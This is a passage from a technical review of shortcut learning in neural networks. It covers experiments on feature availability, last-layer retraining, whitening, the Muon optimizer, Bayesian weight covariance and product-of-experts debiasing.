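Hermann and Lampinen also trained a network to report both features. It represented both, so lack of capacity is not why a network drops the hard feature. Gradient starvation is a likelier explanation. To compare this network with the others, they measured how much each network's activity differed between every pair of inputs, then correlated these differences between networks. Its pattern of differences closely resembled that of a network trained with a perfectly predictive easy feature. Two networks can therefore look alike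 by this measure even when only one has learned the hard feature.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues generate data in which they can control each feature's availability. Each example has a label and two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. The numbers come from normal distributions centred above zero for one label and below zero for the other, and moving the centres further apart raises predictivity. To set availability, they multiply each number by a scale factor, place it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and add the two resulting vectors to form the input. In some experiments they also pass a feature through random nonlinear layers, which a network then has to undo.

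After training, they test the network on 900 probes that evenly cover all combinations of the two numbers. A reliance score compares how closely the network's decisions follow the sign of each feature. It runs from −1 for a network that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut. A network that follows the shortcut on 70% of the probes where the features disagree, and classifies the rest correctly, scores 0.4. Shortcut bias is this score minus the score of the statistically optimal classifier.

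In the main experiments, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, so they tend to err together, which affects how much weight the optimal classifier gives the shortcut. The optimal weights are the class averages multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. If the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, the shortcut's optimal weight is about 0.4 times the core feature's. If the shortcut's accuracy drops to about 78% and the core feature's stays the same, the shortcut's optimal weight is zero. The shortcut still predicts the label well on its own, but it adds no information about the label beyond what the core feature provides.

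Their standard network, with eight layers of ReLU units, relied more on the more available feature when both were equally predictive. When the difference in scale was large enough, it relied more on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. Bias toward the shortcut grew with depth when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's scale. When the features were equally predictive and their scales differed by a factor of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than a network with linear units, in line with the kernel analysis described earlier. Networks also favoured a feature that lay behind fewer nonlinear layers.

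Scale ratios of 32 and 64 are extreme, but a much smaller ratio was enough to bias a network trained on images. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the features were equally predictive, bias towards the circle grew with its relative size. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when it was less predictive than the square.

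They found the same in Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds placed on landscape photographs, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. With the bird's predictivity fixed at 99%, raising the background's predictivity lowered accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all shifted reliance back to the bird. These changes don't alter the correlation between background and label, so availability must explain the shift.

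In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) kept the core feature the same and varied the shortcut. Their "Dominoes" images stack two small pictures, with the shortcut above the core feature, and each picture predicts the label perfectly in training. The researchers measured difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before the prediction of a simple classifier applied to each layer stops changing. The last column of the table gives accuracy with the shortcut blanked out.

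| Core feature (depth) | Shortcut (depth) | Accuracy on core feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |

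The network, a ResNet-18, learned every one of these core features whenever the shortcut was harder. With an easier shortcut, accuracy was at chance in two cases, and in the last row it had a standard deviation of 20 points over the four runs. Accuracy on new images with the shortcut intact was about 99% or higher in every row, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

### Whether the core feature is absent or underweighted

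An accuracy of 51% suggests, but does not prove, that the network never learned the core feature. The blank half of the image is still an input, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) point out in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. If the shortcut is a 0 or a 1, a black square looks more like the 1, which has fewer white pixels, so the network may predict the class paired with the 1 even if it has learned the core feature.

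They therefore used decoding as well. They trained a network on Dominoes images with a 0 or a 1 as the shortcut, then trained a new linear classifier on its last convolutional layer, using images in which the shortcut carried no information. The first version of the paper by Kirichenko and colleagues gives these worst-group accuracies:

| Core feature | Shortcut matches the label in | Normal output | Shortcut blacked out | Decoded | Network trained on core feature alone |
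|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 7 and 9 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Digits 7 and 9 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Coats and dresses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 97% |
| Coats and dresses | 99% | 72% | 78% | 94% | 97% |
| Cars and trucks | 100% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 90% |
| Cars and trucks | 99% | 0% | 62% | 81% | 90% |

With digits or clothing as the core feature, a network could score 0% on images where the cues conflicted and still contain most of the information needed to classify them correctly. Some of that information may have come from the random starting weights, since Hermann and Lampinen found such information in untrained networks. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that training added information compared with a baseline, especially when the shortcut had exceptions. Much of the information about cars and trucks, the hardest of the three core features, was missing when the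 shortcut was perfect. How much is lost therefore depends on the gap in difficulty between the cues and on whether the training data contain exceptions to the shortcut.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When background and bird matched in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. The same network reached 94% on birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on such images. The network therefore had the information about the bird, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

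The scores the network gives each class are also approximately the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. The background's contribution therefore doesn't shrink when a clearly visible bird already accounts for the label. The researchers also reversed the task, making the network name the background, with the bird as the shortcut, and the results were nearly symmetrical. These results seem to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that the background is more available. Pretraining may explain the difference, because ImageNet contains many kinds of birds and may have made the birds more available, whereas Hermann and colleagues trained the network in their main Waterbirds comparison from scratch.

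Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, replaces only the network's last layer, training a new one on a small set of images in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated. They tested it on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair. Gender is the shortcut in CelebA because blond men make up only 1% of the training images. In 2022 the method raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell by about four points on both.

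A new last layer can only use what the earlier layers pass on, so these gains show that the core feature was mostly present but underweighted. In other cases, the earlier layers passed on less of the core feature. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are the shortcut, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 65.9% to 74.7%. On images whose shape and texture conflict, retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on images without their original textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. Training the new classifier on selected features from all layers improved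 worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### What retraining changes inside the network

In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) first varied the share of exceptions in Waterbirds while keeping the number of training images fixed. With 50% exceptions, a ResNet-18 recognised 84% of waterbirds on land. The figure fell to 74% with 25% exceptions, 46% with 5%, and 22% with none.

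They then asked whether particular neurons encode the shortcut. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, a heatmap marks the parts of the image that drive its activity. The neuron's spurious score is the proportion of the marked area that lies on the shortcut, averaged over 50 images. They compared convolutional networks, which build up their representation from small neighbouring areas, with vision transformers, which use attention to combine patches from the whole image.

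In a ResNet-18 trained on the ISIC skin images, scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons consistently focused on the coloured patch that serves as the shortcut, some on the skin lesion, and many on either, depending on the image. In the transformer ViT-B/16, scores were low throughout, and the researchers found no clear set of shortcut neurons. However, the transformer's heatmaps were more spread out, which lowers the score, and several of its attention heads linked the lesion to the coloured patch, so the low scores don't mean that it used the shortcut less.

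Last-layer retraining worked for both kinds of network. The worst group in ISIC is malignant lesions with a coloured patch. This combination never occurs in training, and the researchers created it by inserting patches into test images.

| Network and images | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Average spurious score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
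| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18, ISIC | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ViT-B/16, ISIC | 16% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Le and colleagues did not tune the original networks for worst-group accuracy, so these results are typical rather than record-setting. More importantly, accuracy rose sharply while the scores barely changed. The new layer dropped between 37% and 89% of its connections, but the neurons that remained connected focused on the shortcut about as much as before. The researchers conclude that retraining changes how neurons are combined and does not remove the shortcut. A linear layer can offset the shortcut by subtraction. If two neurons respond to water and only one also responds to webbed feet, the difference between their outputs indicates the feet.

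Disconnecting the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised accuracy on the worst ISIC group only from 37% to 40%. A method that prunes connections throughout the network raised it to 73% and lowered the average score from 0.40 to 0.18. But the shortcut and the core feature share parts of the network. When Le and colleagues removed the components tied to benign images with patches, accuracy on malignant images without patches fell from 57% to about 49%.

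### Larger learning rates

The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, also affects which feature a network uses. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on several datasets built with a shortcut that failed for 2.5% or 10% of the examples. They kept the learning rate constant within each run and trained until the network classified every training example correctly. On test sets without the correlation, accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. This held for fully connected and convolutional networks, and for a pretrained transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds. Large learning rates worked as well as or better than changes to batch size, momentum or weight penalties.

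In the proposed mechanism, the network follows the shortcut early in training and gets the exceptions wrong. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong on those exceptions. Suppose a batch has 90 ordinary examples and 10 exceptions. If the shortcut gives a margin of 2, the exceptions account for about 65% of the logistic loss. At a margin of 4, they account for 96%. The best margin for the shortcut alone is 2.2, so a step that overshoots it produces a strong gradient towards reducing the shortcut's weight. According to Barsbey and colleagues, a network trained with small steps can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

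In support, they report that across learning rates, the peak share of the loss from exceptions during training correlates strongly with test accuracy, though they say a full explanation is still missing. The mechanism also requires exceptions, so it gives no reason to expect large steps to help when the shortcut matches every label. Barsbey and colleagues found an effect in the same direction on ordinary ImageNet classification, but it was about two percentage points at most.

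### Training the cues in stages

None of these experiments directly tests blocking or backward blocking. Hermann and Lampinen, Hermann and colleagues, and Murali and colleagues presented both cues from the start, as in overshadowing. Qiao's blocking tests used stages, but they concerned associations formed within a text, not weight changes made by gradient descent.

Pretraining on ImageNet before training on Waterbirds somewhat resembles forward blocking, since the network is trained on images of birds before it is trained on the correlation between bird type and background. But ImageNet photographs also contain backgrounds, so the network has already been exposed to both cues by the second stage.

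Deep feature reweighting also has two stages, and the shortcut loses its influence in the second, but for a different reason than in backward blocking. The retraining images still contain the shortcut, now paired equally often with each label, so they provide direct evidence against it, which even the delta rule can use. The method also discards the old last layer, so no earlier credit remains there to reassign.

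To test for backward blocking, researchers could train a network on cows in meadows and other subjects elsewhere, then train it on cows and other subjects only against plain grey, and finally measure its response to an empty meadow. A control network would need the same amount of further training on unrelated images, to separate backward blocking from ordinary forgetting. If cow and grass had entirely separate inputs to a linear layer, gradient descent on the grey images would leave the weight on grass unchanged. In a deep network, cow and grass share hidden units, so training on the grey images could strengthen or weaken the response to grass.

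## Experiments with whitening, optimizers and weight covariance

Most experiments in the last section changed the training data or replaced part of a trained network. Other methods leave the data unchanged and use covariance to reduce the advantage of an easy feature. Whitening transforms the features before a classifier learns from them. Muon, a recent optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes), makes each update roughly equal in size across its directions. Bayesian training tracks the covariance between weights.

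Therefore, only Bayesian training meets the requirements for explaining away in weight space. Whitening and Muon change how quickly or easily training can use each feature, which is closer to changing the feature's availability.

### When whitening can change the result

Least squares without a penalty minimizes the average squared error. If the covariance matrix of the features is invertible, only one set of weights does this. Any weights on the original features have equivalent weights on the whitened features that give identical predictions, so whitening doesn't change the best predictor.

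If two features are perfectly redundant, their covariance matrix has no inverse, and whitening can only rescale the one direction in which the data vary. In the earlier 90/10 example, the larger feature was +3 or −3 and the smaller one was +1 or −1. Whitening merges them into a single feature, (3x₁ + x₂) / 10, which is +1 or −1. With a weight of 1 on this merged feature, 90% of the output still comes from the larger original feature and 10% from the smaller. Dividing each original feature by its own standard deviation would produce a 50/50 split instead, but both splits fit the data equally well.

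Whitening matters when training stops before the best fit or when a weight penalty affects the solution. Suppose the larger feature is a shortcut that has the wrong sign in 5% of examples, and the smaller is a core feature that is always right. The table shows how much each feature contributes to the output on an ordinary positive example. The step size is 0.05, as before, and the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, added to the average squared error.

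| How training ends | Original features: shortcut, core | Whitened features: shortcut, core |
|---|---|---|
| At the best fit | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| After seven steps | 0.78, 0.14 | 0, 0.30 |
| With the penalty | 0.64, 0.21 | 0, 0.50 |

With the original features, early stopping and the penalty both produce a classifier that misclassifies every exception, because the shortcut contributes more to its output than the core feature does. After whitening, the classifier learns every direction at the same speed and the penalty shrinks every direction equally, so a partly trained or penalized classifier is a scaled-down copy of the best linear classifier. It gives the shortcut no weight here only because the best linear classifier gives it none. If the core feature were sometimes wrong, both would often give the shortcut some weight.

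### Whitening before a linear probe

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, tested whitening on linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the internal representation of an existing network. Their argument starts from the maximum-margin classifier introduced earlier. Let vₖ be the classifier's weight on whitened direction k, and let λₖ be the variance of the original data in that direction. The sum of squared weights that the classifier minimizes is then

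Σ vₖ² / λₖ.

If the data have 25 times as much variance along a shortcut as along a core feature, relying on the core feature to the same degree incurs 25 times the penalty. Whitening removes this difference by setting every variance λₖ to 1. The same argument applies to logistic regression with a fixed penalty on squared weights.

Whitening also discourages large margins. On whitened data, the maximum-margin problem is equivalent to minimizing the sum of the squared margins while keeping each one at 1 or more, so there is no benefit in using a large shortcut to give ordinary examples very large margins. Puli and colleagues also favoured equal margins. They proved that in an idealized dataset with more examples than features, a linear classifier with equal margins uses only the core feature.

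Equal margins do not guarantee this when there are more features than examples. In the earlier watermark example, both kinds of photograph already had a margin of exactly 1, so this objective would not change how much the classifier relies on the shortcut.

Holstege and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial training examples with a core feature, a shortcut five times as large and a varying number of noise features. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and 50% of test examples. Ordinary logistic regression used the shortcut for most training examples and the noise features to fit the exceptions. After whitening, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than training examples. When there were more, it was lower but still far above the ordinary classifier's.

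A theorem covers the case where noise features outnumber examples and both numbers grow. For this experiment's settings, the theorem's formulas give a contribution of about 0.97 from the core feature and 0.02 from the shortcut. The watermark classifier did worse because its one exception had a large private detail and the other photographs had none, whereas in the theorem every example has noise of the same typical size and many examples share the core feature.

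Whitening requires a good estimate of the covariance matrix. When the number of noise features is close to the number of examples, some directions appear to have almost no variance, and whitening magnifies them greatly. The classifier can use this noise to fit the labels. Whitening with the raw covariance matrix performed poorly in this case, so Holstege and colleagues used an estimator that adjusts each eigenvalue to correct for the small sample.

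They then tested probes on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, using networks already trained on each dataset. They chose the penalty using validation data that contained the same spurious correlation as the training data. Neither the probe nor the choice of penalty used information about which examples were exceptions to that correlation.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over the original features and by 23.6 points over standardization, which rescales each feature separately and leaves their correlations in place. Standardization alone thus lowered the probe's worst-group accuracy by about 10 points. Whitening also significantly improved results on CelebA but not on MultiNLI. Results were similar with newer networks, except that whitening and standardization performed about equally well on CelebA.

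To check the mechanism, Holstege and colleagues measured how much the data vary along the direction each classifier uses. Ordinary probes used high-variance directions, and whitening moved them to directions with much lower variance. This also happened on MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracy barely changed there, perhaps because the shortcut, negation words, was not a high-variance feature. Negation can also be useful evidence about whether one sentence follows from another.

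Whitening added less to methods that already target shortcuts. Holstege and colleagues combined it with deep feature reweighting, automatic feature reweighting and NeuronTune. Automatic feature reweighting gives more weight to examples for which the original network gave the correct label a low probability, and NeuronTune removes features that tend to have large values when the network is wrong.

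On Waterbirds, whitening improved worst-group accuracy for both reweighting methods, but it improved NeuronTune's only compared with standardization. Most differences on the other datasets were not statistically significant. Whitening lowered NeuronTune's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points, and adding it to automatic feature reweighting on CelebA lowered the average accuracy across groups by the same amount.

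The gain for deep feature reweighting fits the account of when whitening matters. The method draws equally from each group, and the smallest Waterbirds validation group had 13 images, so each sample contained at most 52 images across the four groups. A network's last layer has far more features than that, so many classifiers fit the sample perfectly, and the choice between them depends on the size of their weights. Holstege and colleagues add that the other methods had often moved the classifier away from high-variance directions before whitening, so whitening had less to correct.

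### Muon and the digit-and-pixel task

Muon applies a similar idea to the changes in the weights. Any update to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of parts, each linking one input direction to one output direction with a strength called its singular value. In an ordinary gradient step, one singular value may be 100 times another, so training moves much further along one direction than the other. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values to approximately 1. If G is the original update and GGᵀ has an inverse, the result is G multiplied by the inverse square root of GGᵀ, so Muon in effect whitens the update.

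Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compare the optimizer Muon with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. Muon trains faster, and its users include the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4. Dragutinović and colleagues ask whether training faster with Muon means losing SGD's simplicity bias, which they consider useful in some settings.

Their theory concerns a two-layer linear network whose inputs are already white. The relationship between inputs and outputs has several components of different strengths, s. Under gradient descent from a small starting value σ₀, the network's estimate of each component at time t is

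s / (1 + (s/σ₀ − 1) e^(−2st)).

With strengths of 3 and 1 and a starting value of 0.001, the stronger component is half learned at time 1.3, when the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its final value. Under a simplified form of Muon, both components instead grow as t² until they are fully learned. The weaker one finishes at time 1, when the stronger one has reached a third of its final value, and the stronger one finishes at time 1.7.

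The inputs in this theory are already white, so whitening them would not remove gradient descent's bias toward the stronger component. The bias comes from training two layers whose weights multiply each other, which makes a component grow faster as it gets larger. Whitening a network's inputs can therefore have a different effect from equalizing its updates.

To see how this affects shortcuts, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits from MNIST. Each training image also had one bright pixel whose position depended on the digit, so every 3 had its pixel in one place and every 4 in another. Digit and pixel both predicted the label perfectly. They evaluated the network in four ways:

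| Test set | Image | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A 4 with the pixel for 4 | 4 |
| Digit only | A 4 without an added pixel | 4 |
| Misaligned, scored by digit | A 4 with the pixel for 3 | 4 |
| Misaligned, scored by pixel | A 4 with the pixel for 3 | 3 |

With SGD, accuracy on the ordinary and digit-only sets rose together until digit-only accuracy peaked, so the network made little use of the pixel before then. With Muon, the two accuracies diverged earlier. At the end of training, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel on misaligned images, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. The SGD network still followed the digit more often when trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 10.

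Linear decoders could recover both features perfectly from the last hidden layer of either network. Both networks had therefore learned the digit, but the optimizers differed in how much weight they gave the pixel. In the terms of the last section, the core feature was underweighted.

When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on the digit-only set. The digit was the stronger feature, so SGD learned it first. The result reversed when the researchers made the pixel bright enough to be the stronger feature. SGD then concentrated on the pixel, while Muon learned both features. The researchers found the same pattern when only 95% or 90% of the training images contained the pixel, though here they measured accuracy on misaligned images.

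Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, also did worse than SGD when the pixel was faint. These findings challenge claims by Shah and colleagues and by Vasudeva and colleagues that simplicity bias makes SGD more vulnerable to shortcuts than optimizers such as Adam or Muon. The experiments do not contradict each other, however, because the Muon study by Vasudeva and colleagues used a dominant spurious feature, present in 99% of the examples, which corresponds to the bright-pixel case. Dragutinović and colleagues show that the earlier conclusion does not extend to weak shortcuts.

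The comparison of peak accuracies uses each optimizer's best point during training, but someone who doesn't know about the shortcut would have no digit-only images to find that point. The results on misaligned images at the end of training are better evidence of what a user would get.

The digit-and-pixel network's behaviour also resembles what the linear theory predicts without following directly from it, because the network has two convolutional layers. In *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong for Convolutions, but Empirically Effective* (2026), Boissin, Massena and colleagues point out that standard versions of Muon flatten each convolutional filter into a matrix before equalizing its singular values. This does not generally equalize the singular values of the operation that the layer performs on an image.

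Dragutinović and colleagues found a related weakness in tasks without a shortcut. In one task, a linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output that all shared one underlying rule, and it was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. With SGD, the network also answered correctly for the unseen pairings, but with simplified Muon it memorized the trained ones. SGD had a similar advantage in a small transformer that learned number sequences, but this disappeared when the researchers changed the loss function or added standard components such as layer normalization, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to large language models.

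### Dominant and weak shortcuts

A reversal similar to the one with pixel intensity occurs with whitening. Suppose a core feature is right in 90% of examples, a shortcut is right in 85%, and their errors are independent. One feature has size 3 and the other size 1, and training uses squared loss with the same penalty as before. The table gives the shortcut's contribution to the output divided by the core feature's.

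| Larger feature | Original features | Whitened features |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1.92 | 0.62 |
| Core feature | 0.27 | 0.62 |

Whitening moves relative reliance on the shortcut to 0.62, the ratio that the best linear rule for the training data would use, whichever feature is larger. This cuts the ratio to about a third of its earlier value if the shortcut is larger, and more than doubles it if the core feature is larger. Before whitening, the penalty suppressed the smaller feature, which helped when that feature was the shortcut.

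Equalizing directions therefore helps when the shortcut dominates and can hurt when it is weak. The pixel experiment provides the more direct evidence for this, because it varies the shortcut's strength while keeping everything else fixed. The large gain on Waterbirds and the lack of a clear gain on MultiNLI are also consistent with it, but those datasets differ in more than the shortcut's strength.

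Muon does not necessarily stop at the best linear rule. In the linear theory, it finishes learning the weaker components first, so early in training it can give a weak feature a larger share of the output than the fully trained network would. Neither method can identify which feature will fail after deployment, because neither the covariance of the features nor the singular values of an update contain that information. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the high-variance features are the spurious ones.

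### Tracking the covariance of the weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. To make a prediction, it averages the outputs of many sets of weights drawn from that distribution. In principle, this extends the Kalman filter's treatment of two cues to a whole network, since the distribution captures how a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another. If tracking these relationships exactly protected networks from misleading features, more accurate Bayesian inference should make them more robust.

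In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that it often did the opposite. Under covariate shift, the inputs change between training and use, but the correct label for each input stays the same. The researchers sampled weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method that took hours on eight specialized processors even for small networks. They compared the results with ordinary training that finds the single most probable set of weights.

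In one example, they tested a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The Bayesian network was more than five points more accurate than the ordinary one on normal test images, but on heavily pixelated images it was right 44% of the time and the ordinary network 69%. Among small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Bayesian versions were almost 20 points less accurate than ordinary ones on photographs of house numbers. With simulated fog or increased brightness, one Bayesian version performed at chance, while a group of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90%.

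The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black (value 0), so their weights don't affect any training prediction. The data therefore contain no evidence about these weights, and their distribution stays as it was before training. Ordinary training with a weight penalty sets these weights to 0. If noise makes a corner pixel bright at test time, the ordinary network's output doesn't change, but each network sampled from the distribution multiplies the pixel by a random weight.

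Averaging over many samples does not remove the problem, because the network is nonlinear. Suppose a corner pixel has the value 1 and its weight has mean 0 and variance 1. A linear unit's average output is 0, because positive and negative weights cancel. A ReLU unit sets negative values to 0, so its average output is about 0.40.

The same problem arises when some combination of inputs never varies, even if each input does. For example, if a light and a sound always appear together, the difference between their weights stays uncertain. This uncertainty doesn't affect predictions while the cues stay together. When the sound appears alone, a linear model's average prediction is still 0.5, but in a nonlinear network the uncertainty can distort the average.

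The distribution correctly represents the lack of evidence about which cue deserves the credit. The harm comes from averaging over weights that the training data never constrained, not from a failure to explain away. Izmailov and colleagues include spurious correlations among the shifts that harm Bayesian networks, but this mechanism applies most clearly when the shortcut has no exceptions in the training data. If some images show empty meadows labelled "no cow", the difference between the weights affects the predictions, and the distribution narrows.

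To reduce the damage, they proposed a starting distribution that depends on how the training inputs vary. It gives first-layer weights low variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary, which keeps the weights in those directions close to 0. A second version also constrains the sum of the weights to protect against corruption that changes an image's average brightness. Both versions improved accuracy under covariate shift.

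This use of covariance works against whitening. Whitening makes low-variance directions as easy to use as high-variance ones, on the assumption that high-variance features are the likely shortcuts. The proposed starting distribution makes directions without variance harder to use, because unexpected inputs do the most damage there. The two can be compatible if whitening leaves out directions with no variance and treats those with very little variance cautiously, as the estimator of Holstege and colleagues does.

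Full Bayesian sampling is too slow for most uses, so other researchers approximate the distribution over weights with means and covariances. *Kalman Bayesian Neural Networks for Closed-form Online Learning* keeps the covariance between weights that lead into the same neuron but treats different neurons as independent. If one neuron responds to cows and another to grass, this method cannot represent that their incoming weights are alternative explanations of the same label.

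Wright, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation*, extend the approach to correlations between neurons. A forward pass calculates the mean and covariance of each layer's activity, and a backward pass uses the observed answer to correct the weights, layer by layer. The missing piece was a formula for how the covariance between two quantities changes when one of them passes through a nonlinear unit. For normally distributed inputs, Wright and colleagues show that

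covariance of xᵢ with g(xⱼ) = covariance of xᵢ with xⱼ × (rate at which the average of g(xⱼ) changes with the average of xⱼ).

For a ReLU unit, this rate is the probability that the unit is active, so a unit that is active half the time passes on half of the covariance, and one that is almost never active passes on almost none. Treating neurons as independent would set the covariance to zero in every case.

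Wright and colleagues tested the method on classification with changing data, learning how a physical system moves, and adapting a robot-control model. They report that it was generally more accurate than other methods of the same family. These tasks measure how well a network adapts to new conditions, not whether it takes credit away from a shortcut. The method also assumes that a layer's weights are independent of its inputs, which is not strictly true, so it omits some of the dependencies that explaining away might need.

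### Shortcuts among examples in context

The attention layers discussed earlier can also divide credit among cues, using examples in their context. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) tested a standard transformer on contexts that contained a shortcut. The study shows what ordinary attention learns to do with such examples, but not whether delta-rule layers or mesa-layers would do better, because the transformer had neither.

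Each context contained up to 512 Waterbirds images with their labels, followed by an image to classify. A separate pretrained network, DINOv2, converted every image into a list of 768 numbers. The background did not match the bird in 10% of the examples in each class, so a full context included about 25 such examples per class. The image to classify came from a test set in which all combinations of bird and background were equally common.

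In conventional training, the transformer learns to predict the next label at every point in such a sequence. The model did not use the context, and its worst-group accuracy was essentially the same with 512 examples as with two. Because the relationship between images and labels was the same in every sequence, the model could store it in its weights. Harutyunyan and colleagues prevented this by shuffling the 768 numbers differently for each sequence. The model then had to infer the relationship from the context, but worst-group accuracy remained about five points below accuracy on ordinary examples.

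They next changed the images that the model had to classify during training. After each context example, they inserted a query drawn equally from all four combinations of bird and background, and blocked the rest of the sequence from attending to it. The context still contained the spurious correlation, but following it no longer reduced the loss on the queries.

This had little effect at first, because DINOv2 represents birds much more clearly than backgrounds. A linear classifier trained on 512 examples identified the bird about 95% of the time and the background only about 65%. The researchers then added a large, constant signal for the background to each list of numbers, which made the background perfectly identifiable. On this harder version, models trained with balanced queries did far better in the worst group than models trained conventionally, but only if the researchers also shuffled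 the numbers. Without shuffling, the two methods performed identically, and neither was robust.

As with whitening and Muon, the benefit was large only when the shortcut was strong. But here the improvement came from training that directly penalized reliance on the background, because the researchers used background labels to build the balanced queries. The transformer did not learn to discount the shortcut merely from the exceptions in its context.

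The trained model matched and sometimes outperformed established methods that fit a new classifier to each context. It could learn other tasks from context if they had no shortcut, but it failed on new tasks that had one. Training on varied artificial tasks with different shortcuts reduced this failure. The model then generalized perfectly to new tasks generated in a similar way, but its success on other kinds of data depended on how severe the shortcut was.

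## Experiments that supply a rival explanation during training

Whitening and Muon make it harder for a dominant feature to crowd out others during training. The methods in this section instead supply another explanation for the unwanted part of the training signal. If a separate model or an instruction already accounts for that part, the network has less error to correct by learning it.

This resembles forward blocking, except that researchers choose the blocking cue themselves and take it away after training.

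### Training alongside a model of the shortcut

*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) describes a training method for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In MultiNLI, a dataset for this task, negation words are the shortcut, so a model may decide that "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love cats". The method first trains a biased model that uses only features known to be shortcuts, then trains the main model on the residual, the part of the signal that the biased model fails to predict.

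A product of experts can combine a shortcut model with the main model by multiplying their probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The shortcut model stays fixed while the main model learns, and only the main model makes predictions after training.

Suppose there are two labels, and the untrained main model gives each a probability of 0.5. With logistic loss, the size of the gradient on the correct label's score is 1 minus that label's probability, so the main model alone gets a gradient of 0.5 on every example. If the shortcut model gives the correct label 0.9, the combined probability is also 0.9, and the gradient falls to 0.1. On an example where the shortcut is wrong and the correct label gets only 0.1, the gradient rises to 0.9.

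The effect on each feature depends on the sum of these pushes. Suppose the shortcut is right in 90 of 100 examples, the core feature is right in all of them, and both features have the same size. The 10 examples where the shortcut is wrong push against it and in favour of the core feature.

| Total push on the main model | Trained alone | With the shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the core feature | 50 | 18 |
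| Towards the shortcut | 40 | 0 |

At the start of training, the gradient does not push the main model towards the shortcut. Its push towards the core feature falls to 0.36 of the original value, the same slowdown calculated earlier for a network that has learned a 90% shortcut by itself. Here, however, a separate model has learned the shortcut, and the researchers discard that model.

The method still needs exceptions to the shortcut, because the slowdown becomes severe when they are rare. Also, the main model's best weight on the shortcut is zero only at the start of training. As the main model learns the core feature, the best total contribution from the shortcut falls to about half of what the fixed model supplies, so further training would make the main model's weight on the shortcut negative. Once the fixed model is removed, the main model would treat the shortcut as slight evidence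 against the label it usually predicts, instead of ignoring it.

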